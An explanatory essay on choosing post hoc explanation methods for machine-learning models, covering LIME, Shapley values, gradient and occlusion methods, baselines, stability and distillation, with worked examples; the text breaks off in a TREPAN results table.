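# Choosing among post hoc explanation methods, and how the choice shapes what is concluded about a model

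## Black-box models, post hoc explanations and the second choice they bring

Post hoc explanation methods describe how a machine-learning model reaches its predictions when the model is too complicated to read directly. Analysts apply them from outside, after training, to models that assess loan applications, medical scans or a defendant's risk of rearrest. Dozens of these methods exist, most with adjustable settings, and two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. An organisation that has chosen a model must therefore choose an explanation method as well, and it is much less clear how to make this second choice.

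### Models people can read and models they cannot

Most of the models in question come from supervised learning. A training algorithm processes many past cases, each an input paired with a known outcome, and produces a function that predicts the outcome for new inputs. For a lender, the input might be a row of features such as salary, debts and missed payments, and the outcome would be whether the borrower repaid. The trained model is only this function. It captures which inputs go with which outcomes, whatever the reason. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier trained on a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on new images from that dataset.

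Some functions are short enough to follow by eye. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, and a person can trace any case through it. In the late 1970s the statistician Leo Breiman built one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, which had unusually long delays. Breiman (2001) recalls in *Statistical Modeling* that, on the way out, one judge was telling another that this confirmed an old suspicion about the district.

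A random forest gives up that kind of reading for accuracy. The algorithm grows perhaps 100 trees on the same data, with some randomness in how each tree's questions are chosen, and the trees then vote. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one, though the margins varied widely. The forest's error rate was 3.4% against the single tree's 12.4% on a letter-recognition task, but 24.2% against 25.3% on a diabetes dataset. Each tree can still be read on its own, but the vote is hard to interpret because trees that agree on an answer may have reached it through quite different questions. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. Neural networks are hard to read because a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, with weights that interact in complex ways, according to *Methods Overview*,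 a chapter in the 2025 edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Forests and deep networks are the standard examples of black-box models.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form the designer has constrained, for instance to a few rules or to a risk score that can only rise as debt rises. Such a model supplies its own explanation. A black box needs a separate one, often a simpler model that imitates it, and that second model can also be wrong. The distinction between the two kinds is not sharp, since, as Lipton points out, a very deep tree or a linear model with a huge number of features can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

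The usual argument against always using an interpretable model is that it would be less accurate, which Rudin disputes. When Rudin's team worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results let the team repair the data, which improved accuracy far more. Rudin also reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system. Rudin's disagreement with Breiman, whose table seems to support the usual argument, is partly about what to compare. Breiman compared algorithms on fixed datasets, whereas Rudin argues that in a real project the analyst reworks the data after interpreting the first results.

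Practitioners have mostly chosen black-box models. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) still finds a prevailing preference for post hoc explanation and attributes it to the assumed trade-off. For large language models, a readable substitute is mostly unavailable. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to build readable components into the architecture. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that many modern models have no known interpretable-by-design formulation, so post hoc methods are often the only option.

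### Choosing the model

Choosing among candidate models is comparatively settled. In the mid-1970s, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum alone, without paying a chemist to study each one. Breiman's team had 30,000 compounds of known structure. They set aside 5,000 at random for testing and used the rest for training. They first tried two standard statistical classifiers, which were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length. They then tried a decision tree built from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra, which was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for compounds without.

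Nobody had to agree on why the tree worked. The structures of the compounds were already on file, so the team could count mistakes. In general, if *f* is a candidate model and the held-out data consist of *n* inputs *x*ᵢ with recorded outcomes *y*ᵢ, then

error(*f*) = (number of cases where *f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *y*ᵢ) / *n*

In its simplest form, model selection means calculating the same score for every candidate model, however it works inside, and ranking the candidates by the results. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

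Testing models on shared data has worked better than might be expected. Researchers reuse the same test data many times, which in theory should favor models that happen to suit those particular cases. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. They compared the public ranking, which entrants could check repeatedly, with a final ranking on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In an essay with the same title as the book, Hardt adds that models' accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, but their ranking largely does.

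A benchmark score is still a limited test of a model. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that it measures performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem, and that any broader conclusion requires further assumptions. The test is less reliable for language models, because they train on so much of the web that nobody can be sure whether the test data was included. Sometimes, too, many models score almost equally well (the Rashomon set). But when two people disagree about which model predicts better, they at least know what kind of evidence would settle it.

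### Choosing the explanation

In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, Belle and Papantonis (2020) describe an imaginary data scientist, Jane, who builds loan-approval models for a bank. Jane first tries interpretable models, but they are not accurate enough. She then tries several black boxes and completes model selection by choosing a random forest because it performs best.

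The bank's stakeholders then want to know how the forest works. Jane starts with SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the features. The stakeholders ask at what salary a rejection would become an approval. SHAP doesn't show this, so Jane plots how one applicant's prediction changes with salary. Next they ask about a rejected applicant whom the bank's own experts would have accepted. Jane searches for the closest altered application that the forest would approve, and finds that a single missed payment made the difference. By the end Jane has used half a dozen methods on the same forest. The stakeholders are satisfied, but what they have learnt depends heavily on which questions they asked and which method Jane chose to answer each one.

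Molnar describes interpretation as a layer on top of the model, where the analyst can swap one method for another without changing the model itself. Explanation selection means choosing what goes in that layer, which involves more decisions than just which method to use.

The analyst first has to choose a kind of explanation: a score for each feature, an if-then rule, a similar past case, a small change that would reverse the outcome, or a simpler model trained to copy the complex one (distillation). The analyst then has to choose a method for producing it. Feature scores, for example, can come from Shapley values, LIME (which fits a simple model around one input), or many other methods. When Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, the 24 mentions of feature-scoring methods covered 16 different techniques.

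An analyst who has chosen a method must also choose its settings. LIME needs a definition of the neighbourhood around the input, and Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has made explicit what aspect of the explanation the definition is supposed to control. On images, LIME scores patches of pixels, so the analyst must also decide how to divide the image. Lipton asks of such choices, "who is to say which hyperparameters are correct?"

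Even when the method and settings are fixed, someone has to choose which cases to show. Rudin gives an example with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A reader who sees only the husky map will probably think it explains something. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which Rudin considers misleading.

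Finally, the analyst must choose how long the explanation will be. Some methods for simplifying a random forest require the user to set the number of rules in advance, and anyone listing feature scores has to decide where to stop. Reporting only the top three features of a model that uses thirty makes the model look simpler than it is.

In the survey of 34 practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% had not known which method to choose and 26.5% had found it unclear how to set its parameters. The largest group, 44.1%, had not known how to check whether the explanation was any good. These figures are rough because the sample is small. Not knowing how to check an explanation also makes it hard to choose a method and set its parameters.

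### The missing answer key

Jane's bank can check how well its forest predicts by comparing the predictions with its records of who eventually repaid. No record will ever show that a missed payment accounted for 40% of a particular rejection. Explanations usually have no recorded outcome to be checked against, so the bank cannot choose among them in the way it chooses among models. Lipton, writing about visualisations of neural networks, describes this gap as the lack of a "rigorous standard of correctness".

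An analyst can run the model on any input, which allows a partial check of an explanation. If the explanation is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, the analyst can measure its fidelity, which is how often its outputs agree with the black box's. But a surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about what the model computes. Rudin describes a model of rearrest risk that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate built on race could match most of the model's predictions.

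Artificial data offer a partial way out. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the correct explanation to be the true contribution of each part of the input to the model's prediction. On real data this is hard to measure, because removing a feature means putting some other value in its place, and the result may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Their framework builds on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds from which an experimenter can delete the wings cleanly and run the model again. The importance of a part *S* of the input *x* is then the drop in the model's output:

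*g*(*S*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

Even when a model's behaviour is completely known, two explanation methods can give different answers, because "contribution" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a lending model approves anyone with a high salary or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so a method that scores each feature by the effect of removing it gives both an importance of zero. A method that splits the credit equally gives each half.

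Moshkovitz and colleagues see the same gap when they compare explanation methods with deep learning. Deep learning also produced methods long before it had theory, but its researchers could measure predictive performance and drop whatever didn't improve it. For explanation methods, Moshkovitz and colleagues write, "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress".

### What an explanation is an explanation of

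Some of the conflict between methods may be only apparent. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) attributes the disagreements to differences in the methods' goals, so it is worth asking what each explanation is meant to explain, which philosophers call the explanandum.

The most common distinction is scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction and perhaps the inputs close to it, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can look identical. At one point Jane produces a rule for applications similar to the one under discussion: the forest approves the loan if the applicant has a salary above £20,000 and no missed payments. Later a different method, which extracts rules from the forest as a whole, produces practically the same rule and adds that it holds without error for 80% of the bank's customers. A stakeholder who saw only the local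 version would have no grounds for applying it beyond similar applications.

Scope is not the only thing that varies. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, gives a list of possible explananda, avowedly incomplete, which in the lending case would run as follows:

- **One prediction.** How does the forest get from this applicant's data, or data very like it, to a rejection?
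- **The model as a whole.** How does the forest turn applications into decisions across the full range of applicants?
- **What would change the outcome.** What would this applicant have to alter to get the loan? An answer need not describe the forest's mechanism at all.
- **Patterns in the world.** Do people who miss payments really default more often, and has the forest picked that up?

Unlike the rest, the last item concerns borrowers as well as the forest, so even a flawless account of the forest would not be enough to answer it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) explains that other models may predict just as well from the same data while relating the features to the outcome differently, so even a perfect explanation of one model is unlikely to summarize the true relationships faithfully. Yet in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents named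 understanding patterns in data as a goal of their explanations, more than named debugging the model.

Hancox-Li uses "objectivity" to mean the degree to which an explanation sheds light on patterns in the world, and argues that presenting one explanation as correct threatens objectivity when several are about equally good. An analyst who reports one of these explanations without mentioning the others is presenting it as correct.

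## How LIME, Shapley values and gradient methods explain one prediction

Methods that score the features behind a single prediction mostly work in one of two ways. Some alter the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. Others use calculus to find how sensitive the output is to each feature. Either way, the analyst must choose what to compare the input with, and that choice can change which feature scores highest.

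### LIME step by step

A model that is far too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be nearly linear close to any one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. It works on any classifier, because the analyst only needs to be able to run the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input with yes-or-no features that a person can understand. For a text, a feature might be whether it contains a certain word. For an image, it might be whether a certain patch of similar pixels is visible.
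2. Make thousands of altered copies by switching off random selections of these features, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black-box model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few features, and report its coefficients as the explanation.

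In symbols, let *f* be the black box, *x* the input, *z* an altered copy and *z*′ the copy's list of yes-or-no features. LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over all the copies and measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model, with close copies counting for more. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any surrogate with more than *K* features. The weights come from an exponential kernel:

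π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *D* is a measure of distance and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and a copy twice as far away gets about 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy score had not revealed the problem, but once LIME had identified the words, anyone could confirm it by counting them.

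To get this far the analyst has fixed a kernel width, a way of coding the features, a number of copies and a number of features to report. Many analysts presumably leave these at the values built into the software. The documentation of the LIME package gives these defaults:

| Setting | Tables of data | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Feature coding | same quartile as the original, or not | word present or absent | patch visible or hidden |
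| Altered copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Features reported | up to 10 | up to 10 | 5 patches displayed |

The widths are not comparable across the columns, because the package does not measure distance on the same scale for each kind of data. For a table of data, the package by default draws its altered copies around the average of the training data, so an explanation of an unusually rich applicant starts from mostly ordinary ones, and only the weights make it local. The 2016 paper picked the features to report with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. The package instead defaults to adding features one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise to keeping those with the largest weights.

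The feature coding limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation coded as visible and hidden patches cannot identify the sepia tone as the reason, because every patch has it.

### What the kernel width does

A model with a single feature is enough to show why the width matters. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − 3*x* and explain its prediction at *x* = 0. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. To keep the algebra short, replace the exponential kernel with a plain window that counts every point from −*a* to *a* equally and ignores the rest. The least-squares line through the window then has the slope

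∫ *x* *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫ *x*² d*x* = 3*a*²/5 − 3

With *a* = 1 the slope is −2.4, so the explanation would be that raising *x* lowers the prediction. With *a* = 3 the slope is +2.4, which reverses the explanation. With the exponential kernel, the sign of the slope likewise depends on σ. If the samples are spread evenly along the line, the slope is 3σ²/2 − 3, which is negative for σ = 1 and positive for σ = 2.

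The narrow line accounts for 99% of the variation inside its window and the wide one for only 51%, but a better fit inside the window does not make the narrow line a better guide to larger changes in *x*. On a smooth curve like this one, shrinking the window will keep improving the fit until the line describes only the slope at a single point. Someone who wants to know what happens if *x* goes from 0 to 3 would then get the wrong sign, since *f*(3) is 18. Shrinking the window is worse still for a random forest, whose output is flat in most small regions, so a narrow enough window would make it look as if no feature matters.

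Coding the features adds a further distortion, even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived LIME's coefficients exactly for linear models on tabular data. One of their test models, *f*(*x*) = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, had ten features but used only two, with equal and opposite effects. With 10,000 copies and a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave *x*₁ about 11.4 and *x*₂ about −4.1. Changing only the width, to 0.53, made *x*₂ disappear from the explanation.

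This happens because LIME records only whether *x*₂ falls in the same quartile as the original. The coefficient of *x*₂ therefore compares the average output for copies inside that quartile with the average for copies outside it, and at a width of 0.53 the two averages happen to be equal. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against giving much weight to the size of the coefficients, and they found no principled rule for choosing the width.

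Their analysis simplified the software slightly by measuring distance on the original features and dropping the complexity penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg's follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), covers the default version. LIME again handles linear models well, ignoring the features they don't use, but it produces artefacts that may mislead when a model cuts the input space into boxes, as regression trees do. This could affect explanations of Jane's forest at the bank, which is built from trees.

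### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values avoid the kernel width altogether. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out the proceeds of a joint venture among the players. To apply them to a prediction, treat the features as players and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *M* features in all, the score of feature *i* is

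φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The formula looks worse than it is. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in a random order, each taking credit for the change in output at the moment it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. For the loan applicant with both a high salary and a guarantor, whichever arrives first gets all the credit, so each scores one half.

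Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that this is the only acceptable way to split a prediction into a sum of feature scores. They set three conditions:

- The scores must add up to the prediction, once a starting value for "no features present" is included.
- An absent feature must score zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

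Their theorem states that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that adding the features in one fixed order, without averaging over orders, also meets them. The theorem therefore also needs a symmetry condition, that interchangeable features get equal scores. This condition is easy to add, and few people would object to it.

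The practical difficulty is cost. A model with 30 features has over a billion combinations to evaluate. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of them, using the same kind of weighted regression as LIME. They describe LIME's usual weights as heuristic and derive the weights that make the regression return Shapley values:

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) · *k* · (*M* − *k*) ]

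where *k* is the number of features present in the copy and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *M*. There is no complexity penalty. With ten features, a copy that keeps just one of them gets 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME would treat the copy with one feature as the more distant of the two and give it less weight, so KernelSHAP's weights have little to do with closeness. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe for approximating a model near an input.

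### Removing a feature from a model that needs it

The Shapley formula takes *v*(*S*) as given, but a loan model that expects a salary can't run without one, so computing *v*(*S*) requires defining what it means for only the features in *S* to be present. There are three common definitions. In these, *x*ₛ denotes the applicant's own values for the features in *S*.

- **Baseline:** fill in the missing features from one reference input *x*′, so that *v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*ₛ, *x*′ elsewhere).
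- **Interventional:** fill them in from many reference inputs drawn from the data, ignoring what the applicant's other values are, and average the outputs.
- **Conditional:** average the model's output over cases that share the applicant's values on *S*, so that *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ].

The interventional version may pair a banker's salary with a student's rent, a combination that may be absent from the training data. The conditional version keeps to realistic combinations, but it can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of a model that takes two features, *x* and *y*, and outputs *y*², ignoring *x*. In nearly all the data, *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. They explain the prediction for a rare case where *x* and *y* are both 5 and the output is 25. Because *x* = 5 identifies this case, learning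 *x* raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, just as learning *y* does. The conditional method therefore gives each feature half of the difference, 11.25.

The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven, which the baseline method scored as zero. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, the conditional method gave all ten features the same score. This happened because no two patients shared an exact value any more, so each feature alone identified the patient. The usual remedy is to average over patients with similar values, but they found no clear rule for how similar the values should be.

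The conditional and interventional approaches give the same values when the features are statistically independent, but real features seldom are. An analyst who reports "SHAP" values may have used either approach. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional formula, then propose assuming independence to make the calculation feasible, which amounts to using the interventional one.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. That seems correct when the user has a definite purpose. A bank checking whether its forest uses age should avoid the conditional version, which could give age a score even if the forest had no access to it. A medical researcher studying which measurements carry information about a disease might want such a score. But many users have no such purpose, and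 *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

### Gradients and occlusion

For neural networks there is a cheaper approach. A network's output usually has a gradient, its rate of change with respect to each input feature, and standard software computes the gradient for all features at once. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the main formulas side by side, including one for occlusion, which needs no gradients:

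| Method | Score of feature *i* |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, measured at *x* (saliency maps use its absolute value) |
| Gradient × input | *x*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα |
| Occlusion | *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*ᵢ set to 0) |

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two rows with the model 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, which predicts what two investments will be worth in ten years. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound should go into the second investment. Suppose a saver has already put £1,000 into the first and £50 into the second. Gradient times input gives 1,050 and 500, because most of the final sum will come from the first. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a saver who used gradient times input to decide where to put the next pound could choose the wrong investment.

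Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only feature gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the real input. With a baseline of 0, *x* gets a score of 1. In general the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), and 20 to 300 gradient calculations can approximate them.

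Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still differ when they share a baseline. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the smaller number, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

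They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples, and it proves uniqueness again from four different sets of conditions. Such proofs can determine the formula, but the analyst still has to choose the baseline.

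LIME and gradient methods work differently but can give similar results. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, the score LIME gives an image patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels.

### Baselines

All of this can be worked out by hand for a model that multiplies two numbers, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6.

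| Method | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion, replacing with 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |

The gradient gives *x*₁ the higher score. Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) tie at 3. The first input changed from zero to its actual value adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds all 6. With a baseline of (1, 1), *x*₂ scores higher. Changing *x*₁ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and changing it second raises the output from 3 to 6, for an average increase of 2. The increases for *x*₂ are 2 and 4, for an average of 3. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as Shapley values for both baselines. The rankings differ even though every score in the table is calculated correctly and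 the model is fully visible.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. This makes the scores easier to interpret. But integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline any black pixel scores zero, even if it is part of a black cat that the network recognised. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several other common baselines, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image.

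Sometimes the purpose of an explanation suggests a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could pick a reference applicant who shares the real applicant's age and any other feature nobody can change. Those features then score zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant could change. This is sensible for the applicant, but it would hide age discrimination from an auditor who didn't know which baseline the lender had used. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report alongside their scores.

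### The same method on nearly the same input

An explanation can change from one run to the next even when every setting is fixed. LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the input each time, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it "an unstable method by design". Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagreed and warned users not to overlook the uncertainty.

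For linear models on tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis largely resolves the dispute. The coefficients converge as the number of copies grows, with an error bound that halves each time the number quadruples. An analyst can therefore make them more stable by spending more computing time. Fixing the software's random seed also makes the output repeatable, but it only hides the variation. More copies do not remove the effect of the kernel width. With enough of them, LIME at a width of 0.53 will leave out *x*₂ every time.

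Small changes to the input are a separate problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation *e* can move when the input barely does. For each input *x*ᵢ they searched the surrounding small region for the neighbour *x*ⱼ that made this ratio largest:

‖*e*(*x*ᵢ) − *e*(*x*ⱼ)‖ / ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖

LIME and SHAP gave similar explanations for neighbouring inputs to a linear classifier, but their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring inputs to a small neural network. Gradient methods were generally steadier but could also vary. For example, an image network labelled a photograph bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found an almost indistinguishable version that received the same label with probability 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were remarkably different.

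These were worst cases that the researchers had searched for. Some of LIME's variation may also have been resampling noise, since dividing by a very small distance magnifies any difference between two runs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also question whether explanations should always be stable. If the model relies on background noise in one photograph but not in its neighbour, an engineer debugging the model needs the explanation to change, while someone who wants to learn about dogs needs it to stay the same.

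Widening the neighbourhood makes explanations steadier. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for a continuous version of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For both, the ratio is at most the model's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the size of the noise, so doubling the noise halves this limit. But a wider neighbourhood can also reverse the sign of the answer, as the cubic example shows.

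### Five ways to hide part of a flood

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) benchmarked how much these choices matter for a U-Net, a standard image network, that they trained to mark flooded areas on satellite radar images. The training set was 60% of about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods. To explain a prediction, they used a form of occlusion in which they replaced one patch of the image and ran the network again. The patch's score is how far the network's average probability of water falls across the rest of the area it had marked as flooded. A positive score means that the patch had supported the prediction.

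They first varied the patches, using squares of 8, 32 or 128 pixels a side on 512-by-512 images, or irregular patches of similar size that followed the outlines in the image. Larger patches got larger scores simply because they removed more, and they often covered a river and its banks together, so nobody could tell which had mattered. Ancona and colleagues had noticed the same sensitivity to patch size in photographs, where the map highlighted the main subject only when the grey squares were large.

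Schlegel and Hänsch then kept the patches at 32 pixels and compared five ways of filling them:

- **The minimum value in the image.** The maps showed dry land as important almost everywhere. Water looks dark on radar, so the darkest possible patch resembles water, and pasting it onto land confused the network.
- **The average value of dry land, a random value typical of the surroundings, or a patch from another image.** These three gave broadly similar maps. Whether water counted for or against the prediction depended on the scene.
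- **The patch's own pixels in shuffled order.** The maps picked out shorelines, because shuffling keeps the brightness of a patch but destroys any edge that runs through it.

In scenes with wide rivers, filling with the dry-land average gave water positive scores and land negative ones. Shuffling the pixels reversed the signs for the same images and network. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, since Schlegel and Hänsch repeated the random fillings several times and averaged the maps.

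They also tried to find out which maps were right. On 44 test images, they deleted regions in order of each map's ranking, highest first, and tracked how well the predicted flood still overlapped the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. If a map is good, the overlap should fall early. The dry-land average did well in scenes with wide rivers, with the overlap falling to about 0.3 once 30% of the regions were deleted. With shuffling, the overlap stayed high for much longer and averaged nearly 0.7 over the whole deletion. Shuffling mostly did better in scenes with narrow or scattered water, where the overlap averaged about 0.3 with shuffling, and 0.6 to 0.7 with the dry-land average in two of the three groups of such scenes.

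No way of filling the patches was the most faithful in general. The study covers one network and one dataset, and Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the scenes into groups partly by eye, so the exact pattern may not carry over to other models. They are also wary of shuffling's good results, because a narrow river fits inside a single patch and shuffling mixes its water with land. The map then marks the river as important, although the network may only be reacting to the broken shoreline.

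## How distillation and forest-specific methods explain a whole model

A bank that wants to know how its random forest treats applicants in general could collect thousands of LIME or Shapley explanations, but would still have to summarise them. Distillation trains a simple model, the student, to imitate the black box over all inputs, and the analyst interprets the student instead. Random forests allow further methods because an analyst can inspect their trees and count what they do.

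### Distillation step by step

Engineers also use distillation to make large models smaller and faster, and for that purpose only the student's outputs matter. When the student serves as an explanation, its contents matter too. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the inputs on which to run the black box, either real cases or artificial ones that resemble them.
2. Record the black box's output for each input, as a label or a probability.
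3. Choose a class of student, such as a decision tree, a rule list or an additive model.
4. Fit the student to the recorded outputs instead of the real outcomes.
5. Measure the student's fidelity, the share of fresh inputs on which it agrees with the black box.
6. Read the student.

Belle and Papantonis note that analysts mostly compare the two models' accuracy instead of measuring fidelity, which is how closely the models' predictions match. Comparing accuracy is a much weaker check, since two yes/no models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

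The first three steps all affect what the explanation will contain. If the analyst uses only real cases, the student can use either of two features that always occur together. Drawing each feature separately removes the correlation but produces impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same employer, and the student may use some of its few splits on them.

Fitting a student to a forest's labels rather than its probabilities can change which splits the student makes, both near the decision threshold and far from it. A forest that puts one applicant's chance of default at 51% and another's at 99% may reject both. A student fitted to the labels gains no accuracy by separating the two applicants, but one fitted to the probabilities may split them even though the decision is the same.

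An additive model gives each feature its own curve, which is easy to read, but it misses combined effects unless the analyst adds terms for them. A tree captures combined effects well but needs many splits to approximate a straight line. The rule for growing the tree also matters. *ShapShift* (2026), which uses surrogate trees to explain shifts in a model's predictions, finds that trees grown in the standard way often leave too much of the shift unexplained to be usable.

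### Students that are trees

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as it works downwards, because every split divides the remaining cases. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this with an algorithm called TREPAN. At each node, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and runs the neural network on them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before every split, and it works first on the node where the tree has most fidelity to gain:

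priority = (share of inputs reaching the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node)

A split can be a condition such as "at least two of these three things are true". This keeps the tree short but makes each node harder to read. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 splits and compared the results with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
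|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
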